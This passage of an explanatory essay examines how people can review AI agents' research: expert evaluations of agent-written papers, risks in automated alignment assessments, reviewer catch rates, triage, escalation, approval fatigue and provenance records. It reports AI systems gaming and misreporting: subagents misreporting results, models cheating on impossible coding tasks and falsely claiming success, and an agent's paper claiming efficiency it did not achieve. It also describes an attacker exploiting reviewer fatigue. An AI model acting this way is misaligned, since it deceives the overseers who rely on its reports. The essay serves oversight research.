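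Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer matches the kind of data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for its experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers. People stepped in mainly to patch one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose.

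The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both agents had started with ideas that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but dropped those ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tables tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could be useful, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent had discarded all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction in the 110 hours left before the original deadline.

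These faults differ from ResearchArena's invented results. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Subagents, which the main agents started to do parts of the work, misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers were real might have approved both papers, because it took someone who knew the question to see that the experiments did not answer it. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who reviewed AI-written papers for a conference, told Science News that they were technically correct but uninteresting, and that technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment" (*A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*).

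The AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the experts' objections, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But those reviews mixed the most serious objections with minor ones, and mostly returned a "weak reject" when the experts thought the papers clearly deserved rejection. The agents responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford tool, which had recommended acceptance for early drafts. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one or rejected it too.

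The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs to find all this out, according to its summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. That is as much time as the five reviewers in the invented laboratory have for a week's 600 contributions. Researchers looking for the causes of failure read more closely than someone deciding whether to approve a paper, but nobody could read hundreds of contributions a week that closely.

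Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also gave agents no way to abstain, so an agent with nothing worth publishing still had to submit a paper. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the tables question reproduced most of the failings, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them, though newer models could still do better.

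### Why errors in AI research may be harder to catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that approvals could fail where they matter most. It considers a laboratory that uses each generation of agents to study whether the next is safe. The laboratory combines the results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming, meaning not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

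They start from the premise that alignment research includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For instance, a researcher may have to decide what an honesty test in a safe setting implies about a model's behaviour when it could do real harm. On such tasks, reviewers will approve some wrong answers from both people and agents. Carlsmith objects that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He too expects more trouble with the conceptual parts, where evaluation largely consists of people thinking about the arguments.

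Bowkis and colleagues then give several reasons why errors in agents' research should be harder to catch than errors in human research.

**Training selects for errors that people miss.** When developers train an agent on human feedback, they reward work that looks right to the people judging it, which reduces only the errors that those people notice. The effect is like that of the reviewer who removed bugs but left the bad analyses, except that it happens before a reviewer sees the work. There is some evidence that models try to look successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

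But the developers caught those cases, so the cases can't show how many others escape notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also work for the approval of referees and employers. Developers train agents partly on tasks that software can mark objectively, where errors that merely look right have less of an advantage. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their more marketable claims when the experiments failed. The premise is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

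**Agents make mistakes that people would not.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. But unfamiliar mistakes may still be easy to spot, and people can write software to search for common ones once they know about them. A human reviewer may also share fewer blind spots with an agent than with a colleague from the same field. This premise seems the weakest of the four, at least once reviewers have seen the first few such mistakes.

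**Some arguments may be beyond human judgement.** An alignment solution for systems far more capable than people could depend on concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers then couldn't find an error however long they spent. As a partial remedy, Carlsmith suggests that laboratories first automate the alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the results to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. A laboratory could also refuse to act on an argument that nobody understands, but it might lose its lead over a competitor, and it would still need to recognise when its staff only think they understand.

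**Errors in different papers are correlated.** Agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and their studies may share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20 percent before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers were independent, ten of them would divide the odds of scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring the chance down to about 0.024 percent. Now suppose that, after reading them all, people still see a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers uninformative. If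 the theory is wrong, the chance of scheming is still 20 percent, so this possibility adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points to the total. The true risk is then about eighty times the figure in the assessment, even though no paper contains a mistake in its data or code.

Human research has shared assumptions too, and a laboratory could reduce the problem by using models from different developers or mapping what its studies have in common. It could also rely on a few decisive experiments instead of many papers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people would have to trust any agent asked to choose those experiments, and that some correlations will remain unknown. This seems to be their strongest premise, because even careful review of each paper separately would not reveal shared assumptions.

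The most general objection is that human research is full of undetected errors and science has progressed anyway. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and give the example of the light-carrying "aether", which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted but which did not exist. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Repeated testing corrects errors in this way, though less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, however, a laboratory could deploy a dangerous system based on an overoptimistic assessment before anyone found the error.

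Their reply is convincing for a decision of that kind, but less so for most AI research. If the web-page filter doesn't work, the laboratory wastes part of a training run and may notice the problem when it tests the model. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors after review than human work does, and they give no measurements comparing the two. Their argument is best taken as a reason to rely least on approvals where a laboratory can't safely learn from its mistakes.

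### Reviewers whose accuracy nobody measures

A reviewer's catch rate, treated so far as fixed, can fall as the reviewer comes to trust a system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other available information contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may miss a fault they are able to recognise because they never look for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect time pressure from the volume of AI research to make the bias worse.

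Reviewers can easily fall into the habit of approving everything when most work is sound. If 5 percent of contributions are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95 percent of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 70 percent of faults but wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound work is right about 94 percent of the time. A laboratory that judged reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore prefer the one who approves everything. It needs to measure separately how many faults reviewers catch and how much sound work they reject.

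Few research systems seem to come with such measurements. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey what they call the "verification gap", the difference between what research agents can produce and what others can check. They examined the published records of 24 working systems. Developers had released code for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds (starting numbers that make a random process repeatable) or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and it covers only public work, so laboratories may keep better records internally.

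Almost every system in the wider survey involves a person at some point, for example to approve a hypothesis or sign off on code. Ding and colleagues object that developers often present this "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy. If the system records only whether the person accepted or rejected the work, the record doesn't show whether they checked it carefully before approving it.

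The experiments they review suggest that the missing measurements matter, and that people rely on AI both too much and too little. People who overestimated their own skill relied too little on AI advice. Explanations of the advice helped people tell good advice from bad only under some conditions, and an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on it less even when it was right. In another study, people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only what its programs displayed, and the agent did not fully complete any task. The work recovered when people were shown the code. Most of this research concerns people taking advice from AI, so it may not fully apply to a researcher reviewing an experiment.

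It also does not show that human review is futile. In a large study that Ding and colleagues describe, an AI system narrowed a person's options to a carefully chosen few and let the person make the final choice. The person and the system did better together than either did alone.

Researchers can measure how much a reviewer catches by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for errors planted in a report on an agent's research. One group gets the report and the code, and may not use AI tools. The other also gets saved stages of the agent's work and AI assistants that answer questions about them. The comparison tests whether access to the agent's process helps people judge the report.

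A laboratory could try the same thing on its own staff. If it planted twenty faults and the reviewers found six, their catch rate would be around 30 percent, and an approval would lower the chance of a fault from 5 percent to about 3.6 percent. Twenty is a small sample, so the true rate might be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent. The rate would probably be lower for faults that nobody at the laboratory would think to plant.

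## Choosing what people should look at

The five reviewers in the invented laboratory can examine 200 of the 600 contributions its agents finish each week, so the laboratory has to choose which 200. Triage means ranking contributions so that people look first where their review should prevent the most harm. Software can do the ranking, and agents can ask for human review when they are unsure. Both methods miss kinds of faults that nobody expected, so reviewers also need to examine some contributions chosen at random.

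### Ranking by the harm a review can prevent

For each contribution, the laboratory can estimate how much harm a minute of review would prevent:

value per minute = p × L × c / t

Here p is the chance that the contribution is faulty, L is the loss if the fault gets through, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and t is the review time in minutes. Reviewers start with the highest value and work down the list until they run out of time.

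Suppose the web-page filter has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, and a fault would waste 400 hours of work. A reviewer needs an hour to examine it and would catch half of such faults. On average the review saves 0.05 × 400 × 0.5 = 10 hours, or ten minutes per minute spent. A change to an internal dashboard has a 20 percent chance of being faulty, but a fault would waste only five hours. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of dashboard faults in ten minutes, the review saves an average of 0.9 hours, or about five minutes per minute spent. The filter therefore goes first. If a fault in the filter would waste only 150 hours, the dashboard would go first, so the order can depend on the number of hours a fault would waste, which nobody knows precisely. Overestimating that number by the same factor for every item would not change the order.

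Past incidents give a starting figure for p. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at the streaming service Prime Video, found that about 5 percent of changes to its live software led to recorded incidents. That happens to match the invented laboratory's fault rate, but it includes only faults that caused an incident and that engineers traced to a particular change. Such a count could miss a faulty analysis that misleads researchers but never causes an outage.

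The harm L is probably the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. This scale ranks harms, but the formula needs ratios, and leaking all the source code is surely more than 10/7 times as bad as deleting some rows. The amount of later work that depends on a contribution is another clue to L. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for placing AI auditors among groups of agents, prioritizes influential steps and agents that have not been audited for a long time. A laboratory could similarly count the experiments that already use the filter.

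Review time is easier to predict. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents, using simple features such as the size of the change and the types of file it touched. If reviewers had time for only a fifth of the pull requests, the ones its model selected would include 69 percent of those that needed the most effort. But a change that takes a lot of effort to review isn't necessarily faulty, so the model helps estimate t but is of little use for estimating p.

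The laboratory can estimate a reviewer's catch rate, c, by planting faults and measuring what share the reviewer finds. If no reviewer can judge a contribution, its c is near zero and it goes to the bottom of the list, however dangerous it is. Reviewing it would be a poor use of time, but its low rank isn't permission to use it. The laboratory should either keep it out of use or find someone who can judge it.

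### When the risk score is wrong

If the reviewers choose 200 of the 600 contributions at random, they will examine about 10 of the 30 faulty ones and catch 7. Suppose instead that software flags 100 contributions as risky, and these contain 20 of the faults. The reviewers examine all 100 and catch 14 faults. They then examine 100 of the other 500, chosen at random, which contain two faults on average, and catch 1.4 of those. In the same number of hours, they catch about 15 faults in total, more than twice as many.

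The gain depends on how many faults the flagged group really contains:

| Faults among the 100 flagged | Caught there | Caught among 100 random others | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1.4 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 (no better than chance) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 (worse than chance) | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

With a useless score, the reviewers in this calculation catch the same seven faults as with random choice. With a misleading score they catch fewer, though the half of the budget used for random choice limits the loss.

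The first row is plausible. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that scores each proposed code change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. The paper gives an example in which flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If the laboratory's score did as well, its reviewers would catch about 15 faults a week. An earlier baseline model at Meta was much weaker. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 10 percent of changes this model ranked as riskiest contained 27.9 percent of those that led to severe faults. With that model, the laboratory's reviewers would catch about 10 faults a week.

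These figures come from ordinary software, and a score may do worse on research by agents. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) warns that predictors built for human work may behave differently on agents' work, which can look well structured but still hide errors or lack tests. A score built for human work may rely on untidy code as a sign of careless thinking, so it could miss a bad idea that an agent has implemented in tidy code.

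Meta also uses its score to decide which code changes people don't need to read. Over a year, code changes at Meta roughly doubled in length and each developer submitted 51 percent more of them, mostly because of agents. Meta's system, RADAR, now approves some changes and puts them into use without human review. It first checks where a change came from. If the source is a fixed program that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, engineers examine the program once and let its changes through. Examining the program can be an excellent use of an hour under the ranking rule, because a fault in the program would recur in every change it makes.

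Changes written by Meta's agents face stricter conditions. The standing instructions behind them must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. By default, only the 20 percent of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify, but the limit rises to 50 percent for instructions with a strong record. An AI reviewer must then find no sign of risk.

RADAR had put more than 331,000 changes into use by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. These caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if nobody reviews them. The figures suggest the selection works. To find out whether skipping human review mattered, Meta would have to compare changes with similar risk scores, with and without human review.

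### Why some reviews must be random

In the invented laboratory, 20 of the 30 weekly faults are bugs in code and 10 are faulty analyses, such as the filter comparison with four missing runs. Suppose the laboratory trained its risk score on past software incidents, and the 100 flagged contributions contain all 20 bugs but none of the faulty analyses. If reviewers followed the score alone, they would find 14 bugs a week and no faulty analyses, and their records would make the score look excellent. The score would still miss faulty analyses if the laboratory retrained it on the faults reviewers found.

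Only the 100 random reviews include any of the faulty analyses, about two a week. The reviewers would still have to look beyond the pull request to notice anything wrong. In the same 50 hours, they could instead do 25 random two-hour audits, reading the transcript and checking the data. These would include a faulty analysis about every two weeks.

Reviewing contributions at random usually catches fewer faults than reviewing those with the highest risk scores. If the 100 contributions with the next-highest scores contained four faults, reviewing them would catch 2.8 faults on average, compared with 1.4 for a random 100. By choosing the random 100, the laboratory would catch between one and two fewer faults a week, but it would learn which faults its scoring misses.

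How many random audits does it take to find a problem? If a share p of contributions is faulty, a single random draw is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n draws are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one faulty contribution is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits of whether staff understand their work, and the numbers are the same for any kind of fault:

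| Share that is faulty | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The figures in the table are for an auditor who recognises every fault. If the auditor catches only a share c, then p × c replaces p in the formula. At a fault rate of 5 percent and a catch rate of 70 percent, a 90 percent chance of catching at least one fault takes 65 audits instead of 45. The formula also requires independent draws. Auditors come close to this by drawing individual contributions from the whole pool, but not by taking ten from the same agent, because all ten may contain the same mistake.

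Random audits can reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If one of the 600 contributions contained deliberate sabotage, reviewing 200 at random would have a one-in-three chance of including it and about a 23 percent chance of catching it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore say that auditors need to rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

### What a run of clean audits shows

If reviewers audit 100 of the unflagged contributions and find nothing wrong, the fault rate could still be above zero. When the fault rate is p, the probability of finding no faults in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any fault rate that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean audits, the laboratory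 can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3 percent of the unflagged contributions are faulty.

That holds for a perfect auditor, but for one who catches a share c of faults, the limit becomes 3/(c × n). At a catch rate of 70 percent, the limit is 4.3 percent, or about 21 of the 500 contributions that the score did not flag. At 30 percent, it is 10 percent. If the catch rate were 15 percent, 100 clean audits would be compatible with one contribution in five being faulty. A laboratory that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't conclude much from a clean record.

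In the example, 10 of the 500 unflagged contributions are faulty, and the reviewers would find none of them in about one week out of five. After ten weeks they would have done 1,000 audits and found around 14 faults, enough to estimate that between 5 and 17 unflagged contributions a week are faulty. By then, though, the laboratory may have switched to a new model with different faults, and the earlier audits would be less useful for estimating how many faults it produces.

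A laboratory could set a limit on the share of errors it lets through, rather than fixing the number of reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing, one at a time, which AI decisions an expert should audit. It keeps the share of errors that escape below a chosen limit, apart from a small term that shrinks over time, even if the AI's confidence scores are poor. The guarantee assumes that the auditor is always right and that all audits cost the same. The laboratory's reviewers, however, miss 30 percent of the faults they look at, so no selection method could bring the share that escapes below 30 percent, even by sending them all 600 contributions.

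### When agents ask for a person

An escalation rule requires an agent or an AI reviewer to hand a decision to a person. Foster describes escalation as a balance between the burden of interrupting someone and the risk of letting the agent continue. In the terms used above, the agent should ask when p × L × c is greater than that burden.

This can mean asking reviewers a great many questions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tests a software guard that decides whether a coding agent may act or must wait for approval. He counts letting through the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as a needless interruption. With that weighting and a perfect reviewer, the guard should ask whenever the chance that an action is of this kind exceeds 2 percent. On 125 actions that he chose largely for their difficulty, the best policy under his weighting was to ask about almost everything.

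But people who get too many requests stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Turan simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20 percent. When the guard escalates every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42 percent when it escalates 64 percent of actions. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that escalates most routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time.

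Turan says that these results follow from the fatigue he assumed and that he studied no human reviewers. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and at one point the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

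Fatigue seems to be real, but it explains only part of the problem. Even fresh testers approved more than four fifths of the dangerous commands, so fewer requests alone wouldn't have made them careful. Developers protecting their own systems might do better, since the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. The result also comes from Anthropic, which published it to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

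Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch off the safeguard. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

People do object when they are asked about something important. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. Some of that difference is unrelated to attention, because most single actions are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, a person who reads one plan probably exercises more control than one who clicks through fifty commands, which is one reason to place human decisions early.

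Escalation also fails when the agent doesn't ask. An agent that considers four crashed runs irrelevant has no reason to mention them, and the more confident it is in its mistake, the less likely it is to ask. One developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time: "It is very confident, so you don't get to know."

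Some evidence suggests that agents ask more questions when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The laboratory can't find the questions an agent should have asked by counting the ones it did ask, so it needs random audits of work that no agent escalated.

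Some triggers don't depend on the agent's judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check blocks risky actions, and the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session if Claude can't make progress. A laboratory could require a person to approve every change to a large training run, whether or not the agent had doubts. That rule would have brought the filter to someone's attention, but not necessarily the four crashed runs.

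### AI Scientist Mission Control

Reviewers who read contributions one at a time may miss a weakness that recurs across them. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present linked charts for inspecting a whole body of agent research at once. They tried the charts on the first 103 papers from FARS, Analemma's Fully Automated Research System. FARS started running in February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers in more than 417 hours.

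The system works from the papers and from automated reviews by a service called PaperReview.ai. A language model extracts the criticisms from each review, and people check them and sort them into standard categories. The charts then show:

- the spread of review scores;
- which weaknesses occur together, which are more common in low-scoring papers, and how they change over time;
- how the research themes shift, and how scores differ between fields;
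- a map that places each paper by its "novelty" and "impact", to help people choose what to read.

About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, which Pal and Mueller class as acceptable, and very few scored higher. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and insufficient statistical checks were more common among papers that scored below 5. As FARS produced more papers, scores tended to rise and some criticisms became rarer, but the criticism that a paper tested its method too narrowly became more common.

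For a laboratory, the charts of weaknesses may be the most useful part. If the same criticism appears in thirty papers, correcting the agent's instructions once could prevent more harm than reviewing each of the thirty. A person reading a sample might also notice the pattern, but would need a fairly large sample to see that the problem was getting worse.

The map is less convincing as a guide to what people should read. A paper's novelty score is the average, across its keywords, of 1 divided by the number of FARS papers that share the keyword. A keyword found in one paper counts as 1 and a keyword found in twenty counts as 0.05, so "novel" means unusual among FARS's own papers, not new to science. "Impact" is the automated review score. The top corner of the map therefore contains papers with rare keywords and high scores from an AI reviewer. That may be a reasonable place to look for promising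 ideas, but the map doesn't rank papers by how likely they are to contain a fault or how much harm a fault would do, and a paper with invented data and polished text could land in the same corner.

Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the automated reviews may compound. Their demonstration covers one research system, and no domain experts have formally evaluated the tool or its findings. No one yet knows whether people who use the charts find more faults than people who spend the same hours reading papers at random. Planting faults in a few dozen papers and comparing the two groups would test this directly. Pal and Mueller also suggest adding experiment logs, which might allow the charts to show problems that can't be seen in the text.

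### How people spread their attention in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, agreed on a plan with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it ran, probably because they had already divided the work into small tasks that it could finish quickly. When they spotted a mistake midway, some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

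Several developers decided roughly what to review by how much a mistake would matter. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for a demonstration.

To save time, the developers also used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They read the agent's plan as if it described what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

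The first three shortcuts can be sensible when the plan is accurate and the tests are good, but all three would miss the filter's crashed runs if these appeared in neither the test results nor the summary. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is riskier, because the developer's catch rate is lowest there. Another reviewer who knows the language could catch more errors in the same time. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the longer tasks that agents now handle may have changed developers' habits since.

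In Anthropic's usage data, which runs to early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts to when it stops.

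Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users shift from approving each step to stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, and 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without understanding the work. The data doesn't show how many faults passed without an interruption. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, and the people involved often steered the agent rather than independently checking its code.

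Outside Claude Code, Anthropic found human involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. If complex tasks contain more faults or more serious ones, they should get more human attention under the ranking rule, not less. Anthropic suggests that the drop occurs because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see any later review in its customers' own systems, so people may be checking more of the complex work than these figures show.

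## Recording where choices, changes and claims came from

How much reviewers can find out about a contribution depends on the records made while the agents were working. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering something. In research, that may be a result, a claim or a code change.

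Suppose an agent at the invented laboratory reports that a new learning-rate schedule lowers a model's loss by 1.2 percent. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, and the schedule controls how that rate changes during training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text.

### Four kinds of record

People use words such as "log" and "audit trail" for four different records:

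| Record | What it contains | What it shows about the schedule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Every command, file access and message, with its time | The agent launched 17 training runs | Whether the runs were a fair test |
| Data and code lineage | The inputs and code behind a result | The 1.2 percent comes from eight of the runs | Why the agent used those eight |
| Decision record | The options, the choice, who made it and the reason given | The agent left out four runs and blamed a hardware fault | Whether that was the real reason, or a good one |
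| Claim–evidence links | The results that support or contradict each claim | The claim rests on one small model | Whether the results are sound, and what nobody linked |

An action log and lineage are mostly sufficient for ordinary software, because code written beforehand largely determines what a program does. But an agent decides what to do while it runs, as Foster points out. Someone who has the agent's code and instructions still can't tell which training runs it will leave out. Running the agent again may not help, since it may choose differently.

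*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which logs were not enough to trace a claim quickly. The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana, was asked to reduce the computation used in training while keeping accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer. The agent's paper still claimed better training efficiency. The logs showed which code had run, but outside evaluators needed hours to trace how the agent had arrived at its claim. Claim–evidence links could have shown at once that the efficiency claim rested on accuracy figures, though they wouldn't have explained the agent's reasoning.

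### The W3C PROV model

PROV describes the past with three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a dataset, a file or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and in PROV this word covers people and organisations as well as software. Seven basic relations connect the three types:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
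|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | A training run reads version 7 of the data |
| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The run produces a trained model |
| Communication | An activity uses something that another activity produced | The analysis depends on the training run |
| Derivation | One entity comes from another | The 1.2 percent comes from the loss figures |
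| Attribution | An entity is the work of an agent | The write-up is the research agent's |
| Association | An agent has responsibility for an activity | The research agent carries out the analysis |
| Delegation | One agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility | The research agent acts for a researcher |

A reader can follow these links backwards. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the record from the chart to a table of figures grouped by region, and from there to a government dataset and a list of regions. The record also names Derek, who grouped the data and drew the chart on behalf of a company. Betty then knows which steps to check and whom to ask.

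The links don't always show what influenced what. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, an agent may open a paper on learning rates without the paper affecting its choice of learning rate. PROV can record derivation but has no method for establishing it, so somebody has to decide whether there was an influence.

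PROV can also store a plan, meaning the steps somebody intended to follow, so that a reviewer can compare it with what happened. This would help with another AI Scientist error that Rasheed and colleagues describe. The agent planned to test several settings for cross-validation, a method that repeatedly holds back part of the data to test a model. While debugging, it changed the code to run only one setting, but its paper described the full set. Because the code worked, only a comparison with the plan would have revealed the difference.

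### Extending PROV to AI agents

PROV dates from 2013 and has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The extension represents each AI agent, the tools it runs and each of its model calls, including the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. It can also record which machine did the work and how heavily loaded that machine was. These records share a graph with the ordinary data and calculations, so a user can trace a result back through an agent's decision to the data the agent received.

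A programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool and puts the model inside a wrapper, a layer of code that stores each prompt and response. This way, the software doesn't rely on the agent to describe its own work.

Souza and colleagues designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings for the next layer, another program scores the settings, and an AI agent chooses one. Each choice informs the next, so one error can spread through thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer who notices a strange decision can retrieve the exact prompt and response, trace the decision back to the sensor data, and find the later decisions it influenced.

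They tested this on a workflow that imitates the printer, because the live link to its sensors was still under development. The test shows that the queries are possible, but not that engineers find more errors or find them sooner. Also, when a user asks for the reasoning behind a decision, the system retrieves the model's response, which may not contain the real reason.

### Recording the learning-rate claim

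A usable record of the invented claim could have six steps:

1. A researcher asks the agent whether a longer warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises, would lower loss. The record contains the request, the researcher's name and the time.
2. The agent decides to compare the new schedule with the laboratory's default, using a small model. The decision record names the agent as the one who chose this comparison and shows that no person confirmed it.
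3. The agent tries five peak learning rates with the new schedule and keeps the best. It does no such tuning for the default.
4. It launches twelve more runs, six with each schedule, using random seeds 1 to 6. For every run, the record lists the seed, code version, data version, settings and machine.
5. It leaves out all four runs with seeds 5 and 6, because loss jumped partway through both runs with the new schedule. The reason it gives is "probable hardware fault".
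6. It averages the other eight runs and writes the report.

The final losses were:

| Seed | Default schedule | New schedule | In the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.47 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.46 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.47 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.52 | No |
| 6 | 2.51 | 2.54 | No |

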